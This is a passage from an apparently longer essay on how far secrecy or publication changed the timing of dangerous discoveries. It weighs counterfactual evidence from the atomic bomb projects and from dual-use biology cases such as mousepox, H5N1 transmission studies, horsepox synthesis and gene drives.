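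Andreas Mogensen develops this problem in "Maximal Cluelessness" (2021). If the evidence doesn't support any single set of probabilities, a reasonable person might consider a range of them. One plausible rule excludes an option only if some alternative has a higher expected value on every set in the range. Suppose publishing looks better than withholding on some reasonable assumptions about the arms race and worse on others. The rule then permits either choice, even if everyone agrees that publication would bring the weapon forward by exactly two years.

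One reply is that a person who has to act should follow her best guess, however uncertain. But where the evidence is thin, a slightly different guess could give the opposite answer. Another reply is to give more weight to effects that are near and foreseeable. Lenman took cluelessness as a reason to doubt that right and wrong depend on total consequences, so he would not excuse a poisoner because one of the victims might have had a terrible descendant. The range of uncertainty also differs between discoveries. It is hard to see how publishing a cheaper recipe for nerve gas could do great good, but a new method in virology could do so in many ways.

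Cluelessness weakens the critic's case, because a critic who can't tell whether the total effect was good or bad can't claim to know that the discovery was harmful overall. But it doesn't support the would-have-happened-anyway defense, which is that the discovery made little difference, because an effect of unknown sign may be enormous. Lenman's argument depends on the idea that a change of a few weeks can alter all later history, so a researcher who accepts it can't also dismiss a lead time of a few weeks as negligible.

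The researcher could argue instead that nobody can prove she did harm overall. That argument doesn't depend on whether rivals would have made the discovery, and it would equally excuse someone who released a pathogen on purpose. She also could no longer use the usual justification for risk research, that studying the danger does more good than harm. If she replies that only foreseeable effects should count, she again has to estimate how long her discovery left people exposed.

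## How historians estimate what secrecy and publication did to the atomic bomb

The atomic bomb is a good case for estimating the lead time of a real discovery. From 1939, physicists in several countries worked on the same problem, and some published their results while others kept them secret. Historians can learn much of what each group knew, and when, from the physicists' letters, reports and later interviews.

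To estimate a paper's effect, a historian specifies the smallest change to the past that would have removed it, then traces what rivals received and whether they used it. She also checks whether they were already doing similar work and whether something else was holding them back, since a paper on reactors is of little use to a country without uranium.

### Rules for imagining a different past

Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed standards for counterfactual reasoning in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). A historian should state clearly what changes and what is supposed to follow. The principles that connect the two should be consistent with each other and with the change. She should alter as little known history as possible, which they call the minimal-rewrite rule, and her reasoning should agree with well-established theory and known statistical patterns.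 Her claim should also imply something she can check in the actual world. For example, if she claims that Germany lacked a reactor only because it lacked a certain measurement, wartime German reports should describe the lack of that measurement as an obstacle.

Tetlock and Belkin also suggested that historians might consider only the options that people at the time considered. Futures of Science's *Everything You Need to Know About Historical Counterfactuals* (2023) objects that people often fail to see what is possible, just as few physicists in the late nineteenth century expected the coming upheaval in their field. It also prefers a surgical change, like the missing oatmeal, to a realistic story about how the change came about. That suits asking what one paper did, but asking whether a pact of secrecy could have worked requires a realistic account of why the scientists would have agreed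 to it.

Historians of biology disagree about how differently science could have developed. In *Darwin Deleted* (2013), Peter Bowler imagines that Charles Darwin drowned as a young man. He argues that biologists would still have accepted evolution in the nineteenth century, but would have taken natural selection seriously only decades later. Gregory Radick argues that the science of heredity might have given much more weight to the environment if W. F. R. Weldon, a critic of early genetics, had not died in 1906. Such arguments are hard to test because historians use present science to build their imagined histories, which biases them toward what really happened, as Futures of Science's *Losing My Religion. The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (2020) points out.

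This is less of a problem for the bomb, because a uranium nucleus releases the same number of neutrons in every comparison world, so anyone who measured it well would have gotten the same answer. Those worlds could differ in who measured it, when, and whether they told anyone.

Documents written before a discovery was announced are again the best evidence of who would have made it next. Nautilus' *If Not Darwin, Who?* considers who would have made several famous discoveries if the actual discoverers had not. Rosalind Franklin's notebooks show that she had worked out much of the structure of DNA in the weeks before she saw James Watson and Francis Crick's model in March 1953. The biochemist Aaron Klug, who studied the notebooks, concluded that she would have solved the structure, but that her results would have come out gradually. The article also suggests that Johannes Kepler would have put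 the sun at the center of the planets if Copernicus had not, but the evidence for this is much weaker because it consists of Kepler's temperament and the data he had.

### The fission that nobody noticed

In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and produced radioactive substances that they took for new elements heavier than uranium. They had split uranium nuclei, but nobody realized it for more than four years. Later that year the chemist Ida Noddack suggested in print that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces. Other scientists ignored her, and she did not test the idea. Physicists expected a neutron to chip only small fragments off a nucleus, so capable laboratories in Paris and Berlin kept interpreting their results as new heavy elements. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found a much lighter element among the products.

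In 1933, Leo Szilard realized that an element that gave off two particles for each one that struck it might produce a powerful chain reaction, and he set out to find such an element. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), he had not quite reached uranium in his search when he heard that others had discovered fission.

When news of fission spread in January 1939, laboratories in several countries confirmed it within weeks, although they had owned suitable equipment for years without finding it. Fast confirmation shows only that a discovery is easy to repeat once people know what to look for, so it doesn't establish that any of these laboratories would soon have found fission independently.

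The delay in recognizing fission shows that several expert groups can have a discovery within reach and still miss it for years, though one case can't establish how often this happens. If Fermi's group had recognized fission in 1934, Germany and its future enemies would all have known about it five years before the war, and nobody can say with confidence who would have used it most effectively.

### Szilard's appeal for silence

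A chain reaction in uranium is possible only if each fission releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. In early 1939 nobody knew whether fission released any. Szilard, by then in New York, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to keep the answer secret. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a strong group in Paris. He said that bombs might be possible and that he would cable if the Americans agreed to stop publishing.

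Two days later Fermi, who had also moved to New York, wrote to Joliot about his own fission research without mentioning secrecy. His response to Szilard's idea had been "Nuts!" When weeks passed without a cable, the French assumed that Szilard had given up, and in March they published the finding that fission releases neutrons.

Fermi, Szilard and their colleagues at Columbia University had found the same thing independently, and they sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March. A few days later, Szilard and Edward Teller persuaded Fermi to ask the journal to hold the papers. If the French paper had not appeared and the Columbia group had published as it first intended, the world would have learned about the neutrons a few weeks later than it did.

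But Weart found that no other group was doing a similar experiment, although Fermi and the French both thought that laboratories everywhere were working on it. The experiment took ingenuity, a powerful radioactive source and an interest in chain reactions, and few places had all three. If both groups had kept quiet, the delay could have been much longer. As with the two proofs of Parisi's conjecture, the two papers together made more difference than the little that each made by itself.

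Szilard and his friends tried again on 31 March, sending Joliot's group a telegram which proposed that physicists submit papers as usual, to establish who was first, while the journals delayed printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two leading British physicists supported the plan, a group in Washington promised to cooperate, and the editor of the *Physical Review* joined in. Joliot refused, and on 7 April his group sent *Nature* a second paper. Published on 22 April, it estimated that each fission released between three and four neutrons.

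Historians can trace the effects of this second paper. In Britain, it led the physicist George Thomson to warn his government and start experimenting with uranium. In Germany, it prompted Georg Joos to write to the education ministry, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote independently to the War Office. Weart thinks the paper may also have prompted Igor Kurchatov and others to write to the Soviet Academy of Sciences about uranium. He concludes that it set off official research programs in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

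The French estimate of the number of neutrons released per fission was too high. The true figure is about 2.5, and the Columbia group's estimate of about two made a chain reaction look only barely possible. If the Columbia papers alone had appeared that spring, they might have alarmed fewer people. A rival's paper on the same question, published at almost the same time, would therefore not necessarily have had the same effect as the French one.

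It is hard to find a small change that would have made the French agree. They disliked secrecy on principle, and they doubted that everyone would honor a pact that seemed to come from two refugees with little standing at Columbia. They also feared losing funds for nuclear power if others published first, and an American news service had wrongly reported that the Washington group had already announced the same result. Their other reasons would have remained even without that error. Weart suggests that the French might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Niels Bohr or a leading American had written to them about it. But Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, so a letter from him asking for silence would have required more than a small change.

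Even if the French had agreed to secrecy, it might not have lasted. The first French paper was already public, newspapers were running stories about atomic power and weapons, and German physicists surely understood why chain reactions mattered. Bohr doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts. Germany occupied Denmark and much of France in 1940, and might have captured manuscripts there. The outbreak of war would also have given the German army its own reasons to look into fission. Silence in April 1939 could plausibly have delayed the start of German research by months, but there is little reason to think the delay would have lasted years.

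### American graphite and the German reactor

Szilard had more success a year later. The reactors physicists were considering needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940, Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few, so graphite would work. When Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, Fermi lost his temper. But George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia whom the group had turned to the year before, eventually asked Fermi to keep it secret, and Fermi did.

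In Germany, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen measured the same quantity and wrongly concluded in a January 1941 report that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. German scientists then relied on heavy water, which is rare, and never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks that if the Americans had published their figure, "the course of World War II might conceivably have been changed." Richard Rhodes similarly writes in *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986) that the secrecy began just in time to keep German researchers from pursuing a cheap and effective moderator.

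Other historians think graphite mattered much less. According to Mark Walker's *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989), German scientists knew that impurities could spoil graphite as a moderator, but army officials decided that sufficiently pure graphite would cost too much when they could get heavy water from occupied Norway. If Walker is right, the American figure would have confirmed what some Germans already suspected, and Germany would still have had to pay to purify the graphite.

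Even with a working reactor, Germany would still have been far from a bomb. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says the Germans never did the research that had convinced the British government a bomb was feasible. When the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked Werner Heisenberg in 1942 what resources he needed, Heisenberg asked for very little money. Holloway has seen an estimate that the whole German project employed about 1,000 people.

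The two sides disagree partly because they are considering different outcomes. The missing figure could have greatly affected when Germany had a reactor. Germany had plenty of uranium (American troops removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from one area at the end of the war), but its lack of a moderator was a serious obstacle. An authoritative American figure that contradicted Bothe's would at least have given Germany a reason to repeat the measurement.

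The figure would have made little difference to the date of a German bomb if Germany had still decided in 1942 not to build one. But a reactor already running might have changed Speer's decision, so a historian may reasonably let that decision vary. The evidence supports the claim that secrecy hindered the German reactor, but it is much too thin to show that secrecy prevented a German bomb.

The American secret was valuable because of a German mistake that Pegram could not have foreseen. If Bothe had measured carbon correctly, withholding the figure would have gained less than a year. The secret also misled the Allies. French scientists who escaped to England in 1940 were committed to heavy water, and the British adopted their view that carbon was an unlikely choice.

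Germany's failure to build a bomb does not by itself show that Allied secrecy worked. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* points out that the Germans may have had some information about the Allied project but not believed it, or not passed it to the right people.

### A published clue and a telling silence

In late May 1940, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper in which he predicted that a reactor would turn the common form of uranium into a new element, now called plutonium, that could also undergo fission. Weart says that Turner had identified the easiest route to a bomb without realizing it. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had observed the first step of Turner's process, the production of neptunium, without seeing its connection to fission.

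Scientists as far away as Britain protested the letter, but it probably did not lead others to the idea of plutonium much sooner. In July 1940 Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker suggested to the German army that a reactor might produce a new explosive element. Egon Bretscher and Norman Feather in Cambridge had a similar idea that year. Germany had no working reactor, so it could not have made plutonium whatever its scientists had read.

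The letter did help bring about American censorship. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had already begun writing to journal editors to propose that they send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. The protests and the fall of France that month helped win the argument for secrecy. Within weeks Breit's committee controlled what American physicists published about fission, although the United States was not yet at war and the government took no part. When researchers at Berkeley discovered plutonium that winter, they submitted two letters to the *Physical Review*, but according to Bernstein's *Secrets*, the details did not appear until after the war.

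*Stalin and the Bomb*, a review of Holloway's book of the same name, recounts how the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that articles on nuclear topics had suddenly vanished from American journals. Secrecy kept the American results from him, but he inferred from the missing articles that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb. In 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

Flerov's inference probably did not change the date of the Soviet bomb much. Stalin ordered a study of the bomb on 28 September 1942, and Holloway connects the order to intelligence reports, including one about German research. The previous year, a spy had also sent Moscow a British report on the feasibility of a bomb. The Soviet government would therefore have had strong hints even if American journals had kept printing as before. Still, estimates of the time censorship gains should subtract any time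 rivals save by noticing the gap it leaves in the journals. Breit's committee let harmless papers through, but evidently too few to hide the gap.

### What spies did for the Soviet bomb

The British report reached Moscow in October 1941, but the Soviet government did not act on it at first. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Soviet intelligence, suspected a trap because the information from his British spies seemed too good. Soviet research that winter would have been the same without the spy. Kurchatov, the scientific head of the new project, did not see the report until late 1942. He then wrote that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought.

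Later material from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, was far more detailed. The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, used the American design. Yulii Khariton, who ran the Soviet weapons laboratory, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose to copy it because they were under pressure to work quickly.

But the Soviet Union already had strong physicists working on fission. By 1941 Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich had calculated that a bomb would need far less material than most people had assumed, although the German invasion kept them from publishing. They had started from a published paper by Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in England, which gave them an important part of what Soviet spies would later deliver. The same paper led to the memorandum by Peierls and Otto Frisch that started the British project. Peierls later wrote that he had wondered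 whether to publish the paper.

Several people estimated how much time espionage saved the Soviet Union. Gordon Dean, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in November 1950 that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, according to the news report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study by the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, estimated that Fuchs and three other men together advanced the Soviet program by at least 18 months. Later writers often quote Holloway's estimate as one to two years, though Carnegie Corporation (1995) reported it more loosely as "months or even years".

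The committee's estimate has the advantage of specifying what it removes, the combined activities of four named people. In support, the committee argued that the American project would have been at least 18 months further along if the United States had known early in the war what the Soviet Union learned by the end of 1945. The comparison is weaker because different things slowed the two projects. The United States, unlike the Soviet Union, had uranium from the Belgian Congo and an undamaged economy. The four people also included Bruno Pontecorvo, who had fled east in 1950, although the committee admitted that it did not know whether he had passed on any secrets before he left.

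Wellerstein (2015) is more skeptical of any figure for how much time spying saved the Soviets. In his replies to readers of *Why spy?*, he says the time saved is hard to quantify because Soviet scientists did not fully trust the stolen information and redid all of the work. He adds that most of the work of making a nuclear weapon is producing the fissile material, and that the Soviets had to figure out most of that themselves.

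A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose a design takes *D* years, the material takes *M* years, and the two efforts run side by side. The bomb is ready after max(*D*, *M*) years. If spies shorten the design work by *s* years, they bring the bomb forward by

max(*D*, *M*) − max(*D* − *s*, *M*).

If the design would have taken five years and the material four, spies who save three years of design work bring the bomb forward by only one year. If the material would have taken five years or more, they don't bring it forward at all.

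There is good evidence that a shortage of materials seriously constrained the Soviet project. When Germany invaded in June 1941, the Soviet Union had no significant facilities for extracting uranium ore and no promising deposits, according to Physics Today. A review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books says this limited the choice of reactor. Soviet scientists lacked the heavy water for one type, and a graphite reactor would have needed much more uranium than they could get. The American graphite figure was therefore of little immediate use to them, though it would have been valuable to a rival that had uranium.

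Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that in August 1945 the Soviet government still didn't know where it would find the uranium. It learned only in 1946 how large the deposits in its zone of Germany were. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the Soviet project in some way, and about half of them were mining or looking for uranium. Khariton helped to find about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and he recalled Kurchatov saying that this had saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. The figure rests on Khariton's memory of Kurchatov's remark and concerns a reactor rather than a bomb, but a year saved by one lucky find is comparable to the usual estimates of the time saved by all the spies.

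Spies can also speed up production by showing which methods work. The congressional committee emphasized this because the United States had built three kinds of uranium enrichment plant and Fuchs knew about the one that proved best. But Soviet engineers still had trouble with enrichment and produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951, so knowing that a process had worked in Tennessee evidently left them a great deal to do. They also had to shut down their first production reactor for a year.

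The scale of the Soviet effort also mattered. In May 1945 Beria and Kurchatov were asking for about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb a top priority. If there had been no spies but Hiroshima had still been bombed, the Soviet Union would still have had a crash program from August 1945, but with less idea of how to proceed.

Forecasts from the time are a poor guide to when the Soviet Union would have built a bomb without spies. Once Hiroshima had shown that a bomb was possible, American officials were preoccupied with how soon another country would build one, as Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes. In December 1947, CIA analysts doubted that the Soviet Union could produce a bomb before 1953. They were trying to predict the actual date, which turned out to be 1949, so the gap of more than three years is their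 error and not a measure of the time espionage saved. Kurchatov's own first target was 1947, which he missed by two years. These forecasts are six years apart, so they can't be used for or against an estimate that espionage saved one or two years.

Soviet scientists' sincere belief that they had done the work themselves is also weak evidence that they could have done it as quickly without help. Kurchatov could not say where his information came from, and many of his colleagues believed that another Soviet group had worked on the same questions. He gained a reputation for remarkable intuition. When the archives opened around 1990, some scientists learned that results they had thought were Soviet were partly American.

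The hydrogen bomb offers something closer to a controlled comparison. In 1948 Fuchs gave the Soviet Union an account of early American ideas for such a weapon, and the Soviet government set up two groups to study the problem. Zeldovich's group saw the stolen material, but Igor Tamm's group, which included Andrei Sakharov, did not. Sakharov came up with a different design, and Soviet scientists tested it in August 1953, before anything based on the material from Fuchs. The comparison shows that Soviet physicists could make major advances in weapons without good intelligence, but it doesn't show that such intelligence is useless, because the American ideas Fuchs described were poor.

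This evidence best fits an estimate that stolen information saved the Soviet Union between a few months and two years on its first bomb. A saving of a few months is more likely if Soviet scientists would have had their own design ready by the time they had the plutonium. The saving could have been closer to two years if the information also helped them avoid mistakes in production, or gave Stalin the confidence to build several expensive plants at once.

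### Official publication and the Nth Country Experiment

The United States also published a good deal about the bomb itself. In August 1945, days after the bombings, the army released an official history of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth. The Smyth Report explained the general science and described how the project organized its work, but left out the details of the weapons.

Without the Smyth Report, Stalin's scientists would still have had Fuchs's much more detailed information, so the report probably taught Kurchatov little. But Kurchatov kept the stolen documents from most of his staff, whereas any Soviet engineer could read a published book. The report may therefore have helped more with coordinating thousands of people than with solving any particular problem. *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), by the historian Michael Gordin, supports this reading. According to a review in Shepherd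 Express, Gordin found that American publications were not enough to build a bomb from, but gave a highly organized state a general blueprint. The report probably had little effect on the date of the first Soviet test in 1949, because uranium was scarce regardless of what engineers had read.

The Smyth Report could have mattered more to a country without spies. In the fall of 1945, William Stephens and eight young colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania held seminars that used the report as a starting point. According to Physics Today (2012), they extrapolated as far as their knowledge allowed and had a dense technical volume ready for publication by early 1946. A defender of the report could say that people this capable would have worked out much of the material anyway, but a critic could answer that they learned where to begin from the report.

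The Nth Country Experiment, which ran from 1964 to 1967, tested whether outsiders could design a nuclear weapon from unclassified sources. The American weapons laboratory at Livermore gave the task to a few physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience, and concluded that they had produced a credible design.

The result supports Wellerstein's view that fissile material is a greater obstacle than design. It is poor evidence about the 1940s, though, because the physicists knew from the start that a bomb was possible and could read two more decades of open research. They also did not have to find uranium or build a reactor, which would have required many more people and much more time, even for a country with the same design.

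## The defense tested on dangerous biology

A country with a bomb design still needs uranium, so stolen or published information can save it only a limited amount of time. Many biological dangers have no comparable bottleneck. Lewis, Millett and colleagues argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018) that information, rather than biological material, is increasingly the main security concern in biology. If so, a single paper can supply a larger share of what a misuser lacks.

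How much sooner publication gives someone a dangerous result depends on how capable they are of discovering it. Lewis and colleagues reason that publishing an easily discovered result does little harm if the only likely misusers are a few sophisticated organizations, because they probably know it already or soon will. Publishing the same result can be risky if there are many unsophisticated misusers, since many of them could never have found it themselves.

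Suppose a state weapons program would have found a published result on its own in a year, while a large number of small groups would have needed twenty. Suppose the yearly chance of misuse is 0.1% for the state and 0.05% for all the small groups combined. Publication then adds about 0.1 percentage points of risk through the state and a full point through the groups, even though the state is more likely to misuse the result in any given year. This assumes that the small groups could use what they read. Lewis and colleagues point out that money, equipment and hands-on skill also limit misusers, so the same information may be hazardous in the hands of a rogue state and harmless in those of a terrorist. Even so, the argument that any good laboratory would have found the result does not account for less capable groups.

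### Mousepox

In January 1998 Ron Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and their colleagues in Canberra were trying to make a virus that would sterilize mice, which cause expensive damage to Australian grain crops. They used mousepox, which does not harm people but is closely related to smallpox. The altered virus should have done the mice no serious harm, but all ten mice were dead by the end of the month, according to *Designer Bugs* (Cohen 2002). By November the team had found that the virus also killed 60% of vaccinated mice. The results, published in February 2001, raised the obvious worry that someone might alter smallpox in the same way and defeat the vaccine.

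Several people said that the result was no surprise. Within days, BioCentury's *Mouse contraceptives gone bad* (2001) told the biotechnology industry that it followed from what immunologists already knew. Two scientists at Ramshaw's own institution, Müllbacher and Lobigs, made a similar point later that year in a letter, *Creation of Killer Poxvirus Could Have Been Predicted* (2001). Lewis and colleagues report that the two concluded the team should never have attempted the work. If the result was predictable, the researchers look worse because they should have seen the danger, but their paper looks less harmful, since a well-read misuser could have seen it too.

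The earlier literature gives this view some support. Jackson said that four previous papers had described increased lethality in a related virus after a similar change, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*. He did not mention vaccine failure in describing those papers, and that was the more alarming part of the 2001 result.

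Before the experiment, the researchers told two Australian review committees in their proposal that they might create a virus lethal to the mice, but they called this unlikely because similar mice had resisted mousepox in earlier tests. Neither committee raised any concern beyond routine containment. The danger of engineered pathogens was not obvious to everybody outside the field either. The biophysicist Steven Block had led a 1997 study of them for the US government, and critics had dismissed it as too futuristic. Block told Cohen that he was "enormously relieved that someone did this", because it gave people an example they could not dismiss.

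Even a predictable result needs somebody with a reason to produce it. Jackson's team was working on pest control, and the Canberra school where it kept its mice was one of the few places where scientists could work with mousepox. The team knew for about 27 months before publication that the virus could overcome vaccination, and no other group seems to have reported the same thing in that time. In the earlier example, where rivals are equally likely to have a 50% or a 2.5% yearly chance of making a discovery, 27 months without a rival report raises the probability of the slower case from 50% to about 82%.

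That calculation treats the lack of a publication as a sign that nobody had found anything, which may be wrong. Lewis and colleagues mention stories of researchers who got a surprising and possibly hazardous result, threw out their virus stocks and published nothing. If the stories are true, other groups may have found similar effects more often than the journals suggest, though discoveries that are discarded and never published do not inform people who might misuse them.

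The Australian government approved publication partly because it expected rediscovery, and worried that another group might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realizing that the virus could become much more dangerous. This is a better argument than saying that the news would have come out anyway, because it gives publication a purpose, which is to warn other researchers. But, like the case for publishing software flaws, it depends on a fairly high rediscovery rate, since there were few people to warn if hardly anyone was likely to repeat the accident.

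The paper's lead time was probably close to zero for the general idea that such a change could make a poxvirus deadlier, because that idea was already in print. The evidence suggests a lead time of years rather than months for the finding that vaccination failed, but it is too thin to support a figure. Some experts also credited the paper with prompting work on smallpox drugs. If those drugs would otherwise have come later, the period of extra exposure was shorter than the lead time.

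### Two studies of bird flu

The H5N1 influenza virus spreads among birds and has often killed the people it infected, but it does not pass easily from person to person. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands told a conference in Malta that his team had produced a form that spread among ferrets, the usual animal model for human influenza. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached the same general conclusion with a different type of experiment. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

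The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, voted unanimously in December 2011 against publishing either paper in full. As *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* explains, the board wanted the journals to leave out the details another laboratory would need to repeat the work. In March 2012 it considered revised versions and changed its mind. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) record a unanimous vote for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12 to 6 vote for publishing Fouchier's after further review.

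By then most of the board thought the research less dangerous than it had first seemed. A second reason, according to board member Ken Berns in *One Study, Two Paths*, was that nobody had found a workable way to send the missing details to the scientists who needed them, and no agency would take on the job. Neither reason depended on the claim that others would soon have made the same discovery. Withholding the details could have kept back only part of the information, because Fouchier had announced his success six months earlier and potential rivals already knew that it was possible.

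The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded both of the teams that reported the same finding in the same year, as its director confirmed in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (Collins, 2012). What looks like a textbook multiple therefore had a common cause, and a different decision by one agency might have prevented both discoveries. Removing only one paper would have delayed the finding by a few months at most, as with the two proofs of Parisi's conjecture.

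Suppose a funding program gives each of two teams a 60% chance of getting a certain result within three years, and each would have a 5% chance without the program. With the program, the chance that at least one team succeeds is 84%. If either team were removed, the chance would still be 60%, so each can truthfully say that the other would probably have got the result. Without the program, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. Although the second team is good evidence that the first was replaceable, it is poor evidence that the discovery would have happened without the program.

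The flu teams were less dependent than the two in the example may be. They used different approaches, which suggests that NIH had not simply funded the same experiment twice, and each had a base outside the United States where it might have found other funding. Concern about H5N1 was also international, so a Dutch or Japanese agency could have had its own reasons to pursue the question. It is unclear how far the studies depended on NIH, but because they shared a funder, they cannot count as two separate confirmations that the discovery was inevitable. Teams can also share an agenda without sharing a funder, for instance when they attend the same conferences and read the same list of unanswered questions.

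In January 2012 the lead researchers on both papers and 37 colleagues agreed to stop this kind of research for 60 days. They kept extending the pause and ended it a year later, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. The group of likely discoverers was small enough that many of the people whom either team might have named as "somebody else" could be persuaded to stop at the same time. But the pause bound only those who signed it. It also began after the results were known, so it does not show that they would have agreed to stop beforehand.

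The board's split vote also casts doubt on treating the papers as duplicates. Its members judged the papers separately, and six objected to Fouchier's but not Kawaoka's. If those six were right to see a difference, Kawaoka's paper could have replaced Fouchier's as a scientific finding without being as useful to someone intent on misuse.

Some people thought that nature was more likely than another lab to produce such a virus first. Lewis and colleagues note that the features of Fouchier's virus had all appeared in wild strains, though never together, which could mean that the wild virus was already evolving in that direction. In that case, studying it early would help those who monitor outbreaks. The World Health Organization (WHO) counted 860 confirmed human infections between 2003 and 2018, and the wild virus had still not begun to spread reliably between people. That doesn't prove it never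 would, but anyone who defended the work in 2011 because they expected this to happen naturally within a few years would have been wrong.

Each study on its own therefore had a short lead time. Nobody has a good basis for estimating the combined lead time of the two, because it depends on what the field would have done without American funding.

### Horsepox

Horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, is not a significant disease in people. News emerged in 2017 that David Evans and Ryan Noyce at the University of Alberta had rebuilt the virus from its published genetic sequence. They published their account in January 2018. The company Tonix paid for the work because it wanted a safer smallpox vaccine.

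Evans and Noyce did not deny that their method could help someone make smallpox. In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (2018), they argued that locking up the remaining smallpox stocks had already stopped being enough. In their view, other scientists had shown this for viruses in general by rebuilding the much smaller poliovirus in 2002, and the horsepox paper only confirmed what experts knew.

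Evans gave a different impression when he told NPR, in a story carried by KPBS (2018), that "someone had to bite the bullet and do this," which implies that nobody else had. In the fifteen years between the poliovirus and horsepox projects, no one published a synthesis of any virus in the smallpox family. Synthesizing a larger virus was harder, and it may have been impractical in the early years. But some laboratories must have been able to try toward the end of the period, so their inaction suggests that they lacked a reason to.

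Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, found the scientific case for a horsepox vaccine weak and the business case weaker. If he is right, it is hard to see who else would have paid for the project soon, even though it needed only modest funding from Tonix. A sponsor who did want such a vaccine might have used a stored natural sample of the virus instead of synthesizing it. Evans had considered the sample and decided that it did not suit his purposes, but another scientist might have chosen differently.

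The main reply to the claim that the work was obvious is that doing something teaches more than arguing that it can be done. *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* makes this case, pointing out that the published account told readers how the team had dealt with the difficulties it met, so others who wanted to rebuild smallpox would face less uncertainty and waste fewer attempts. The synthetic biologist Drew Endy, who sat on a WHO committee on smallpox research, said of the team's account that there were "things in this paper that I wouldn't know how to do". Some virologists thought that the technical advance was small.

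These judgments can all be correct, because they concern different readers. A leading poxvirus laboratory may have learned almost nothing from the paper. An able scientist from another specialty, like Endy, may have been spared a long period of trial and error. A reader with no laboratory skills still could not have used it. The defense works for the first and third readers but not for the second, the one a security agency would worry about.

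Nobody can give a reliable lead time for the demonstration. The falling cost of making DNA suggests a short one, but demand for horsepox was weak, which suggests a long one. DiEuliis and Gronvall (2018), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, treat the affair partly as a lesson in how hard it is to forecast the risks and benefits of a particular discovery. Evans and Noyce have good grounds for saying that the synthesis was possible by 2017, but much weaker grounds for saying that someone else was about to do it and publish the details.

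### Gene drives

The scientists who first described the danger of gene drives did so before they had built any. A gene drive is a genetic element that passes to nearly all of an organism's offspring instead of the usual half, so it can spread through a wild population even if it does not help its carriers. Researchers hope to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that carry malaria. The danger is that one might escape from a laboratory, or that someone might release one without the consent of the people affected.

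The geneticist Austin Burt had proposed a way to engineer gene drives in 2003, but suitable tools were hard to make. Biologists then developed the CRISPR method of editing genes in 2012 and 2013, and it was cheap and easy to adapt. In July 2014 Kevin Esvelt and colleagues at Harvard explained in *Concerning RNA-guided gene drives for the alteration of wild populations* that CRISPR should make gene drives practical in many species. They proposed safeguards and asked for public discussion before anyone went ahead. In March 2015 Valentino Gantz and Ethan Bier of the University of California, San Diego, reported in *The mutagenic chain reaction* that they had made a working version in fruit flies.

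If Gantz and Bier had the idea on their own, removing Esvelt's paper would have delayed public knowledge of it by eight months at most. The two papers alone do not establish that they did. Gantz and Bier presented their invention as a faster way of producing mutations in laboratory animals, which suggests that they came to it from a different problem. But Esvelt's proposal had been freely available for those eight months, long enough for a fly laboratory to read it and try it. Notes or drafts from before July 2014 would be much better evidence of independence than the order of publication.

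Even if Gantz and Bier did borrow the idea, a long lead time seems unlikely. Burt's proposal had been in print for more than a decade, the missing tool had just reached laboratories all over the world, and many geneticists were looking for uses for it. The case for "somebody else would have" is stronger here than for mousepox or horsepox because a known obstacle had recently disappeared and many people could take advantage of that. A year or two is a reasonable guess.

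The order of events may have mattered more than the lead time. Because Esvelt and colleagues published first, biologists first learned of the idea in a discussion of ecological risks and how to contain them. Without that paper, they would have first learned of it as a technique that already worked. Gantz and Bier also warned about accidental release, which makes the difference smaller. Still, Esvelt can defend his disclosure without claiming that it changed nothing, by saying that the method was about to arrive and that he used the remaining months to prepare people for it.

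### A warning years ahead

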